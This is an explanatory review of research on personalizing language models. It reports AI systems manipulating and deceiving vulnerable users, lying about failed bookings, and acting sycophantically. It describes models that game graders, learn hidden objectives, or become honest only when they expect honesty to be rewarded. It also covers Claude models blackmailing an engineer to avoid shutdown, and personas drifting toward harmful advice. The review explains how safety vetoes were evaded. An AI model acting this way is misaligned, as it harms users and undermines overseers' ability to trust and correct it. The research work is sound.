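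Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its prompt contains a certain trigger. Backdoors usually come from deliberate attacks, but ordinary training created this one, with a type of user as the trigger. The researchers suggest that a user could accidentally create one by rating answers while the chatbot has a stored profile of that user.

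Paid raters offer some protection against this, because the model normally has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can learn to exploit weaknesses that most raters share, but not the weaknesses of a particular rater.

Williams and colleagues had a model trained on users of whom 10% were vulnerable write out its reasoning before answering. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes misread the user's situation to make the justification work. Its reasoning often expressed a willingness to deceive users for the users' own good, so a reviewer could have found warning signs, but a reviewer searching for openly hostile intentions would have found very few.

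The experiment's main weakness is that no real people took part. The simulated users followed instructions about what to reward, and the descriptions at the start of each conversation made the groups easier to tell apart than they might be in ordinary chats. The researchers also call the setup for advice about risky choices unrealistic. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which involved real people and found that RLHF can teach models to mislead human raters on factual and programming questions. The stakes in that study were lower, and the raters weren't ordinary users.

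Eshuijs and colleagues later got mixed results from larger models, which suggests that the outcome varies more than this experiment implies. A developer therefore can't assume either that a more capable model will be safe or that it will learn to exploit people.

### Why safety data and vetoes sometimes backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing two public safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the model learned much of the harmful behavior. But its scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

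A likely reason is that the model learned good behavior on ordinary prompts from the safety data and harmful behavior toward people with certain traits from the users' ratings. Dubiński and colleagues saw something similar when ordinary chats hid the effects of insecure code without removing them.

The researchers then used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, and a harm score from 1 to 5 with a veto for anything above 2. In another version, they used the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the harm score and the bad examples didn't add up when the two were combined.

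In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. It then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Users will discover a lie when they arrive at the airport without a ticket, but they may never suspect the chatbot if it persuades them to stay home.

The vetoes failed for different reasons in different settings. When the model discouraged a booking or left out the drawbacks of a risky choice, GPT-4o-mini often failed to detect the problem. In the therapy and political settings, the vetoes removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones.

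If the veto removes every answer with a harm score above 2, but vulnerable users still prefer answers that score 1.9 to those that score 1.2, training pushes the model toward the limit. Discarding an answer that exceeds the limit removes its reward but adds no penalty, so nothing pushes the model back if it starts to go over. Using vetoed conversations as bad examples adds a penalty, but only for harm that the second model detects.

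### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A related problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

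OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update combined several changes that had looked good separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of these changes added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

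OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can happen even if the primary reward stays the same. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, while the thumbs reward scores it 2 points above. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs reward 0.2, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind overall. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.2 points ahead, and training starts to favor it. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

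The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Memory can have this effect even when the reward isn't personalized.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions. The users' approval was weak evidence of safety, because approval was also one of the things the training had rewarded.

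The case shows that a commercial developer trained on users' approval and released a model that pleased people in harmful ways. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs reward in particular contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, said the reward had "likely" amplified the sycophancy, and reported no experiment that removed each training change in turn. Neither account describes separate rewards for separate users. The sycophancy was widespread enough for OpenAI to notice it within days. If it had affected only a small group, as in the therapy experiment, the company might have taken much longer to find it.

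OpenAI's remedies included more personalization, such as new ways for users to give feedback and a choice of default personalities. A preset is safer in one respect than a reward for approval, because the user chooses it before seeing the answer. A user can ask for a friendly tone without rewarding the model for agreeing with them on a particular question. But if the developer then trains the Friendly preset on its users' thumbs-up ratings, that training brings back the incentive to agree with them.

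### From pleasing users to pleasing the grader

A model trained on many rewards might also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader will score highly and providing it. The grader is whatever scores the answer, such as a reward model in training or an evaluator in a safety test. Researchers call this strategy reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a model can exploit a flaw in the reward out of habit, without considering the grader. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes good behavior earns the reward.

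Anthropic built a model that shows what such a strategy could look like. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a model on documents describing all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other 5.

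If the model had only learned 47 separate habits, it should have ignored the other 5 errors. It seems to have learned to do whatever it believed reward models liked. However, the researchers designed the training to produce this result, and the model had read about the 5 errors in the documents. The experiment shows that a model can learn such a strategy, but not that ordinary training would teach it. If a personalized model learned the tastes of 47 users, then read a description of 5 more and satisfied them too, that would count as a success.

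Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behavior in AI, looked for reward-seeking that arises without such a design (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). In one example, a user asked a version of a model from late in training for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

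Such reasoning is an unreliable measure, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. So the researchers changed the model's beliefs and measured the effect on its behavior. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward one way of writing a loop in Python, while the developer prefers another. A second copy read matching documents with the preferences reversed. If $f$ is the first way of writing a loop and $\neg f$ is the other, their measure is

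$$\text{grader gap}=\mathrm{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

The first term is how often the model uses $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ rewards $f$ and the developer $D$ prefers the opposite. The second is how often it uses $f$ when it believes the reverse. If the two rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows the developer's preference has a negative gap.

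The method makes the two preferences conflict because the results would otherwise be ambiguous. A model that had read only about the grader's preference might follow it assuming that users and developers wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues measured the gap in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on abilities and included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. The average gap stayed small when the documents set other parties against each other, with no grader involved. So the training had mainly made the model more responsive to graders, rather than to authority in general.

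The late version's honesty also depended on what it believed about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. The late version behaved very differently depending on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, while the early version's behavior changed little. The result was the same in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report to a regulator.

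The researchers checked the measure on models whose tendencies they knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks. The cheating version had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat less thoroughly. The original gpt-oss-120b's 33-point gap also suggests that a model can be somewhat sensitive to graders before anyone trains it to cheat.

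A personal reward model grades a personalized model's answers. As long as the reward model predicts the user's preferences correctly, serving the user and seeking reward lead to the same answers. But errors are common if the user has supplied only a few choices. When the reward model overrates an answer, a model that aims to serve the user might avoid it, while a reward-seeking model would give it. Højmark and colleagues didn't test this case. They tested conflicts between a grader and users and developers, but they didn't give different users different rewards.

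### From varied tasks to varied users

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures behind these changes, and tests it on real training runs. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies, such as seeking reward, that work across many environments (types of task together with their rewards).

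A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that on each task, a policy starts out using a trick specific to that task in 1% of its answers and reasoning about the grader in 0.01%. Both strategies earn equally high rewards, and each training step on a task raises the odds of each by 1% relative to doing neither. Reasoning about the grader carries over fully from one task to another, while the tricks don't carry over at all.

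After 1,000 training steps on a single task, the policy uses the trick in about 99% of its answers and the reasoning in 1%. If the same 1,000 steps cover ten tasks, each trick gets only 100 steps of training while the reasoning gets all 1,000, and the policy ends up using the reasoning in about 67% of its answers.

A more detailed model in *Physics of RL* also lets the policy get better at each strategy during training. If reasoning about the grader initially earns more reward on average, and carries over between tasks at least as well as other skills, enough variety makes it dominate. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes. *Physics of RL* calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic, including that progress with one strategy doesn't help with the other. A reader also pointed out that arithmetic carries over between tasks but isn't reward-seeking, so variety should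 favor useful general skills too.

These papers vary the tasks, but the calculation has the same form if ten users replace the ten tasks. Only a tenth of the training reinforces a habit that pleases one user, while all of it reinforces the skill of working out what any user wants. But users' tastes often overlap, which weakens the pressure to learn that skill. If 80% of users want formal answers, a policy that is always formal pleases that 80%. Working out each user's taste earns more reward only if the policy guesses right more than 80% of the time. If the users are evenly split, the policy only has to guess better than chance.

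Individual rewards should favor a general strategy for pleasing people much more than presets do, because there are far more of them. A provider with seven presets can train each one thoroughly, and a label in the prompt shows which reward applies, so the model could learn seven separate habits. A provider with millions of individual rewards can't train a habit for each person, so its model would have to infer people's tastes from clues.

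*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that training that alternates between objectives can produce a general strategy, a separate policy for each condition, or repeated switching between strategies. The outcome depends on how easily the model can tell the environments apart and how strongly training pushes it to reuse the same internal mechanisms. Clear personality labels would presumably favor separate policies.

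Even if varied users do favor a general strategy, the model might learn to seek the user's approval instead of the grader's score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that safety researchers focus too much on models that care about reward in particular, because similar motives are at least comparably plausible. One such motive could be a desire for the current user's approval, which would earn high rewards across many users and fit conversations where the model sees a user but no grader.

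However, one shared reward model often scores answers for all users. If it overrates long answers or agreement for nearly all of them, exploiting that error raises the reward in nearly every conversation. Training on varied users could then favor a strategy aimed at the reward model, because its errors are more consistent across conversations than the users' preferences.

Researchers could test these possibilities by training copies of one model on rewards from one user, ten users and a thousand users, with the same tasks and amount of computation. They could then use Højmark and colleagues' method to measure whether the copies sided more with graders or with users. Until someone runs such an experiment, it remains a plausible guess that what holds for varied tasks also holds for varied users.

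### Rewarding what users would endorse later

The reward encourages flattery because it is based on users' quick reactions. A developer could instead ask users for a considered judgment, or wait to see how the advice turned out. In the earlier example, the 2% who like flattery might rate it lower after acting on it. If their later ratings matched everyone else's, treating them differently would not increase the reward. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it had no results to report yet.

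Some experimental evidence supports waiting to collect ratings. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues simulated what happened after a user followed a chatbot's advice, and only then collected the rating. Training on these delayed ratings reduced misaligned behavior compared with training on immediate ones, with both of the training algorithms they tried. In a study with real people, the resulting model was also better at helping participants reach their goals, and they were more satisfied with it. However, the training ratings came from simulations, so the paper doesn't show how well the method works when outcomes take months to appear.

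Delaying the rating helps only if the later rating reflects the user's interests. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, the simulated users gave some of their ratings after making a risky choice. They had enjoyed it, so the model learned to recommend it. A new smoker may likewise be satisfied for years. If a company measures satisfaction by whether people keep using its product, a user who has become dependent on the chatbot also counts as a success.

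Williams and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work arguing that a longer horizon could even strengthen the incentive to manipulate, because it gives a model time to change what a user wants. When they trained on conversations of up to ten steps, they saw no significant increase in harmful behavior compared with one or two steps. But the longer training was unstable, so they attribute this result to a weak training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

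A developer can also reward conduct that people other than the user have judged to be good, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did with their beneficial traits. This gives the model no reward for agreeing with a mistaken user. But the model can still learn to please the grader, and the late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied shows that a model's honesty can come to depend on what it predicts the grader will reward.

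Each user also supplies few later judgments. If one conversation in twenty led to a decision whose outcome the user could later judge, the average PRISM user, who had fewer than six conversations, would supply about 0.3 such judgments. A provider could pool these judgments across users to learn which kinds of advice people come to regret, but it would still have to rely mostly on quick reactions to learn what a particular person wants.

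## Whether a core character survives personalization

A developer that offers several personalities wants to change the model's manner without changing its core character. The developer can check this in three ways. It can ask the model the same questions under every personality and compare how often the model agrees with a mistake or answers a request it should refuse. It can measure whether the model's internal activations stay close to those of the default persona. And it can remove the personality and see whether the default returns.

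The last check matters most after training, because the changed weights remain even when the prompt is gone. Prompts and memories don't change the weights, so the default character returns in a new conversation without them. Their effects can last within a single conversation, because the model's earlier answers stay in the context.

The studies of real users, stored profiles and assigned personas all concern prompts and memory. They measure how much a fixed model's behavior changes with the text around a question. Training on personal rewards might make the same weaknesses permanent, but these studies can't test that.

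### Two weeks of real conversations

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 students at American colleges to use a research chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. Each student had one continuous conversation with GPT 4.1 Mini and sent an average of 90 queries. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts, with and without a student's conversation as context. Every question ended with some version of "Was I wrong?"

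The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be at fault. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. The researchers supplied the history either as the full conversation or as a memory profile, a short summary of the user that a model extracted from that conversation. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

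| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

In three models, a memory profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it summarized, even though it contained less information. The prompt that delivered the profile also told the model to personalize its answer, which may explain much of the difference. Memory features in commercial products may include similar instructions, so a developer could test the effect of its instructions separately from that of the memories.

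Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers filled the context with unrelated synthetic chats of the same length, sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jain suggests in MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. The Llama results are less reliable than the others because the researchers had to exclude the 38% of students' conversations on which the model produced gibberish.

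GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, did not become more agreeable with either kind of history. Its character was stable but not especially frank, since 41% of its answers without context did not suggest any fault.

Jain and colleagues also had two of the models explain policies on ten political topics, and the students rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding the conversation made no significant difference by itself. But when the model could infer a student's politics accurately, students rated its explanations about a quarter to half a point closer to their views. Better knowledge of users would therefore make this mirroring more common, even if the model's tendency to mirror stayed the same.

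### What PRISK's percentages mean

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with PRISK, a set of 3,000 questions and scenarios. The models answered with no personal context, with a user profile, with memories retrieved from earlier conversations, or with both a profile and memories. A profile covered ten attributes, including age, profession, health and preferences. The memories were synthetic.

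The paper reports average degradations of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. These numbers are easy to misread as the share of answers that got worse. They are falls in points on three scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | What a score of 100 means | No personal context | Profile and memory | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant personalization | The answer has no needless personal references | 100 | 54 | 45.9 |
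| Preference narrowing | The answer includes every option useful to this user | 81 | 40 | 41.7 |
| Sycophancy | The answer doesn't drift toward the user's preferences | 87 | 25 | 61.7 |

For the first and last measures, a language model graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the grades to the 0-to-100 scale, so one grade is worth 25 points. An average fall of 61.7 points therefore means answers lost about two and a half grades out of a possible four.

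Not all of this concerns core character. A model that mentions someone's divorce while explaining a math problem is tactless but can still get the problem right. Adding a profile lowered accuracy on knowledge and math questions by at most 4.3%. The averages also include large differences between models. With a profile and memory, GPT-5.4-mini kept 96.5 points on irrelevant personalization, while Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 15.6.

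The sycophancy score comes closer to measuring core character, but it combines two behaviors. One is failing to correct a user who is clearly at fault. A Gemini 2.5 model did this 67.5% of the time without a profile, and adding a profile raised the rate by 19.5 points. The other is giving up a neutral stance to favor the user's preference. When the researchers reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides.

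That second result is alarming if the user asked for a neutral assessment. But if someone who prefers trains asks how to get to Lyon, an answer that favors trains is useful. Wang and colleagues accept this, and say that their scores measure behavioral change and that whether the change is desirable depends on the task.

They also tried a simple remedy, asking the model to consider whether it needed the profile and memories before it answered. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for irrelevant personalization improved from 15.6 to 91.0. Sycophancy was harder to remove. Gemini 2.5 Flash's sycophancy score improved from 14.9 to only 34.0, compared with 99.8 without personal context. A model can evidently stop mentioning a user's profile and still take the user's side, so a reviewer who looks for obvious personal references would miss most of the problem.

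### Kindness, agreement and refusals

Ideally a model would adapt its tone to the user without adapting its judgment. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, measured changes in tone and judgment separately in nine models. They put a randomly chosen user description, covering traits such as age, education and personality, before each question and didn't tell the models what to do with it.

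The descriptions generally made the models more emotionally supportive, but their effect on judgment depended on the model's role. In personal advice, the models became more likely to question how the user framed the problem. On moral conflicts from the Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used, they became gentler but no less likely to assign blame. In debates, where the model acts more like a peer, they became more open to the user's position.

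Kelley and Riedl's results on moral conflicts seem to contradict those of Jain and colleagues, possibly because the two studies gave models different information. Jain and colleagues gave three of their models a summary of a real person's conversations, told them to personalize, and saw large increases in agreement. Kelley and Riedl used invented descriptions and gave no instruction. Information about a user may therefore harm a model's honesty less than an instruction to use it. An experiment that varied the instruction and kept the description fixed could settle this.

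Personal context can also affect refusals. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), Guo, Guo and colleagues found that harmless memories about a user made models more likely to treat harmful requests as legitimate. Across several memory systems and models, harmful requests succeeded 15.8% to 243.7% more often than without memory. These increases are relative, so if 10% of requests succeeded without memory, between 11.6% and 34.4% would succeed with it.

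This is a clearer failure than a change in tone, because OpenAI and other developers say their safety rules are the same for everyone. It arises because context legitimately changes what some requests mean, and a model that ignored context would refuse many reasonable questions from nurses or locksmiths. The model has to use what it knows about a person without treating familiarity as evidence of good intentions.

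### Personalities that leave honesty alone

*The Alignment Floor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested personality prompts, which describe what the model should be like, rather than profiles of the user. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon's Nova Lite, a model with lighter alignment training, system prompts for different personalities. A simulated user then confidently asserted something false, and the researchers counted how often each model agreed.

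| Personality prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nova Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 30% |
| Enthusiastic and assertive | 15% | 50% |
| Creative and curious | 15% | 45% |
| Anxious and cautious | 20% | 45% |
| Thorough | 15% | 40% |
| Warm and cooperative | 15% | 35% |
| Skeptical | 15% | 5% |

Zhang and colleagues call the level of alignment that a model keeps under every personality its alignment floor. Claude had a high floor and Nova Lite had none. Unexpectedly, the warm prompt did less damage than the enthusiastic one.

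The samples are too small to support that ranking. Each percentage comes from 20 answers, so the rise from 30% to 50% is a difference of four answers, and the researchers calculate a 17% probability of seeing one that large by chance. They give more weight to the finding that all five ordinary personalities made Nova Lite more sycophantic, which they say would happen by chance only 3.1% of the time. But that figure assumes the five comparisons are independent, and all five use the same baseline of six sycophantic answers. If that baseline happened to be low, every personality would look harmful.

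Under the proposed threshold, a model is safe to customize if its highest and lowest rates differ by less than 10 points. With 20 answers per personality, a model whose true rate is 15% for every personality would have a standard error of 8 points on each measurement, so it could easily fail by chance. A developer using this threshold would need hundreds of questions per personality.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also among the 13 models tested in PRISK, where its sycophancy score fell from 49.0 without personal context to 12.4 with a profile and memory. It therefore looks very stable in one study and very unstable in the other. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it had to reject false statements, and the prompt contained no information about the user. In PRISK, it had to make judgments on which people can differ, and it was given the user's preferences. Claude's honesty about facts may well survive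 an enthusiastic personality, but that gives little assurance about its advice to someone whose preferences it knows.

Some evidence suggests that a model's default persona can return after the model is assigned another. *Persistent Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models playing eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of over 100 rounds. Although the prompt assigning the character stayed in place, the models' style, knowledge and measured personality traits moved back toward those of the same models with no character. This happened faster when users asked for practical help, such as recipes or travel plans, than when they interviewed the character about itself.

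Safety changed in the same direction. Models playing a character at first followed more harmful requests than they did without one, but they refused more as the conversation went on, until they behaved much like the default.

For most users, this recovery would come too late. The test conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large public collection of real chats, and the models were least safe in the first rounds. The characters were also far more extreme than a commercial preset like Friendly. The researchers never removed the prompt, so the study measures how well the default competes with a persona, not how well it recovers afterwards.

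### The Assistant Axis

All these studies judge the model by its answers. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for the default persona in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Its method resembles the one for building persona vectors but covers hundreds of characters at once.

The researchers began with 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and trickster. Each model played each role under five system prompts and answered 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. For each role, the researchers discarded answers in which the model hadn't really adopted the role and averaged its activations over the rest. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most.

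The strongest direction was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other. The default persona was almost at the professional end. It was somewhere in the middle on the other main directions, so the strongest direction best distinguishes it from the other characters the model can play.

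Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation of the default persona minus the average across all roles. Pushing a model's activations away from the Assistant end made it more willing to claim a human name and a life history. Pushing them toward that end made it less likely to comply when a prompt assigned it a harmful character.

Part of the axis exists before alignment training. When the researchers applied it to base models, which are trained only to continue text, pushing them toward the Assistant end produced more descriptions of therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Alignment training seems to have built the default persona largely from human characters the base model could already represent.

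Lu and colleagues tested when models leave the default persona by having other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations with vulnerable users and in philosophical discussions about the nature of AI, even though they had not been prompted to adopt another persona. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

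The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. The model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before. This helps reconcile the drift with Luz de Araujo and colleagues' finding that characters fade. Emotional conversations move a model away from its default and requests for recipes move it back, so a long conversation can do either.

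Distance from the Assistant end of the axis only roughly predicts harmful answers. Its correlation with harmful answers on the next turn was between 0.39 and 0.52, so it accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Angel and demon personas are about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A developer could use the axis to choose which conversations to review, but would still have to read the answers.

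### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues also tried to hold models in place with a method called activation capping. If $h$ is the activation at one layer, $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed, the method replaces $h$ with

$$h - v\,\min\big(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0\big).$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 5. An activation at position 7 on the axis doesn't change, because the minimum is zero. If the activation is at position 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds $2v$ and moves it up to 5. The cap changes only the activation's component along the axis. It doesn't change the model's weights, and the developer can switch it off at any time.

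The researchers set the cap near the default persona's usual position and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On prompts that assigned the models harmful characters, the cap reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. The researchers tried many settings and chose the ones that did best on the same prompts and tests, so the result on new prompts might be somewhat worse. Without the cap, the prompts drew harmful answers most of the time, so many remain even after this reduction.

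Capping could also work against personalization. If a single direction affects both a model's manner and its limits, a cap that protects the limits will also restrict the manner. In Llama, the traits least like the default included sarcastic, irreverent and flippant, which are roughly what someone who picks a Cynical preset wants. None of the four ability tests measures whether a capped model can still play a chosen personality.

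Results from one way of creating a persona may not hold for another. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared personas created by prompting with personas created by steering activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, a conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest when prompted, but the most dangerous when activations were steered toward the same traits. Training is a third way to create a persona, so a developer who has tested a personality as a prompt would need to test it again after training the model on a reward for that personality.

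### Three possible outcomes

Training one model for many personalities could leave it with one character and many manners. It could also wear the character down a little with every reward, or produce separate characters for separate contexts. These outcomes would look different in tests:

| Outcome | Tested with no personality | Tested under each personality | As training continues |
|---|---|---|---|
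| One character, different manners | As honest and safe as before | The same | Stays the same |
| Gradual erosion | Worse than before | Worse than before | Declines everywhere |
| Separate characters | As honest and safe as before | Good under some, bad under others | Differences grow |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to false claims and GPT 5.1's answers to the students' questions fit the first pattern, but both results come from prompting. The large falls in PRISK don't show erosion in the table's sense either, because deleting the profile would restore the model's earlier behavior. The warmth training that Ibrahim and colleagues tested comes closer, because it made models less accurate without any prompt.

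Separate characters are the hardest to detect, because the default model passes its tests. One example is the therapy chatbot that exploited only the most gullible 2% of its simulated users. *RL creates split personas* argues that separate characters are the normal result of enough reinforcement learning. According to the paper, a model learns to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn the reward in the current context, and training favors a consistent character only where consistency increases reward.

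A persona in this sense includes beliefs as well as values. The post's example is a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to decide whether to publish a malicious software package. The model noted that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation because it didn't recognize the authorities that certified its connections, though those authorities were genuine. If training rewards a model for attacks and never penalizes it for attacking a real target, deciding that a target is real can only lower its reward.

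The same could happen with personal rewards. If anxious users rate reassurance highly, a model could learn to believe, when it talks to them, that reassurance is what they need. Williams and colleagues saw something like this when their model justified harmful advice as good for the user. The post suggests, with less confidence, that training a stronger good character could make such reasoning more common, because the model would then have to rationalize the rewarded behavior before doing it.

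If this is right, asking a model how it would treat an anxious user is a poor test, since the persona that answers may not be the one that later talks to the user. To test that persona, the developer has to recreate the context of the conversation. But a reader of the post reports that models stop and answer honestly if someone asks them, while they are cheating, "are you doing what you should be doing?" That is anecdotal, but it would mean that a question can bring back the default character even while another is acting.

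The post calls the argument far from proven. The pattern could also come from a single character that works out what each grader wants. One way to test this would be to describe a new kind of user to the model. A character that tries to please graders should adapt to the description, while a collection of learned personas should fall back on the most similar familiar context.

### How far character training carries

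Whether one character can survive training on many personalized rewards depends partly on how well developers can train that character. Anthropic's Claude 4 models behaved well in ordinary chats but sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer in fictional stories where they faced being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train this behavior out.

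Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted a temptation very similar to those in three tests of misbehavior. The model's rate of misbehavior across the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the answers so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%.

They then trained on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. These conversations are quite different from the tests, in which the AI itself is tempted and can act on its own. Yet training on them improved the test results as much as training on 28 times as much data resembling the tests, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behavior.

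Both results are encouraging for anyone who wants values to hold under personalities that training never covered. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude, which misbehaved fairly often even under its own name, did so significantly more often when the AI in the story had a different name. They think the model had partly detached from the character that safety training gave it and fallen back on how AIs behave in the fiction it was trained on. A product that lets users rename the assistant or give it a new identity may cause the same detachment.

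Researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs, to change what the model expects of AIs in general. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement in alignment lasted through later reinforcement learning. This persistence matters for personalization because personal rewards would probably come late in training, after the developer had established the model's character.

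OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a more discouraging result from a similar idea. A model trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about misaligned AIs. Any effects on questions close to the documents tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. The models, documents and tests all differed from Anthropic's, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

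Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic needs interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, partly to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment. He also notes that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading that reasoning is therefore becoming a less reliable way to tell which character the model is expressing.

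If training generalizes poorly across personas, honesty that a model learned as the default assistant may not extend to the Cynical preset, and bad habits learned under the Cynical preset may not extend to the default assistant. A developer who relies on poor generalization to contain a bad reward should expect it to also weaken the protection that honesty training provides under other presets.

### Users whose values differ from the default

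Keeping the model's character the same has so far counted as a success, but someone chose that character, and it may fit some users badly. A reward model trained on pooled choices learns the majority's taste, and it also learns the majority's values if most raters share one outlook. A user who puts family duty or religious observance above personal independence may then get advice that treats those commitments as problems to overcome, even with the tone set to Friendly.

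Zhang and colleagues start from this concern. They see personality prompts as a way for AI to respect different values and cultures, and they want a reliable floor so that developers can allow more variation above it. They acknowledge that a floor doesn't resolve conflicts between users who want incompatible things.

Some existing tests of core character use majority opinion as the standard. Jain and colleagues relied on a Reddit forum's judgments of who was at fault to decide whether an answer was sycophantic. This is reasonable for many everyday conflicts. But if the dispute is about how much an adult child owes their parents, a model that sides with the user might be flattering them or taking their moral tradition seriously, and it would get the same score either way.

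More personalization doesn't always serve users better. In the PRISK tests, models left out different useful options depending on attributes such as the user's gender, age and health, which the researchers found amplified social stereotypes. A model may adapt to assumptions about a user's group even when that user wants something else.

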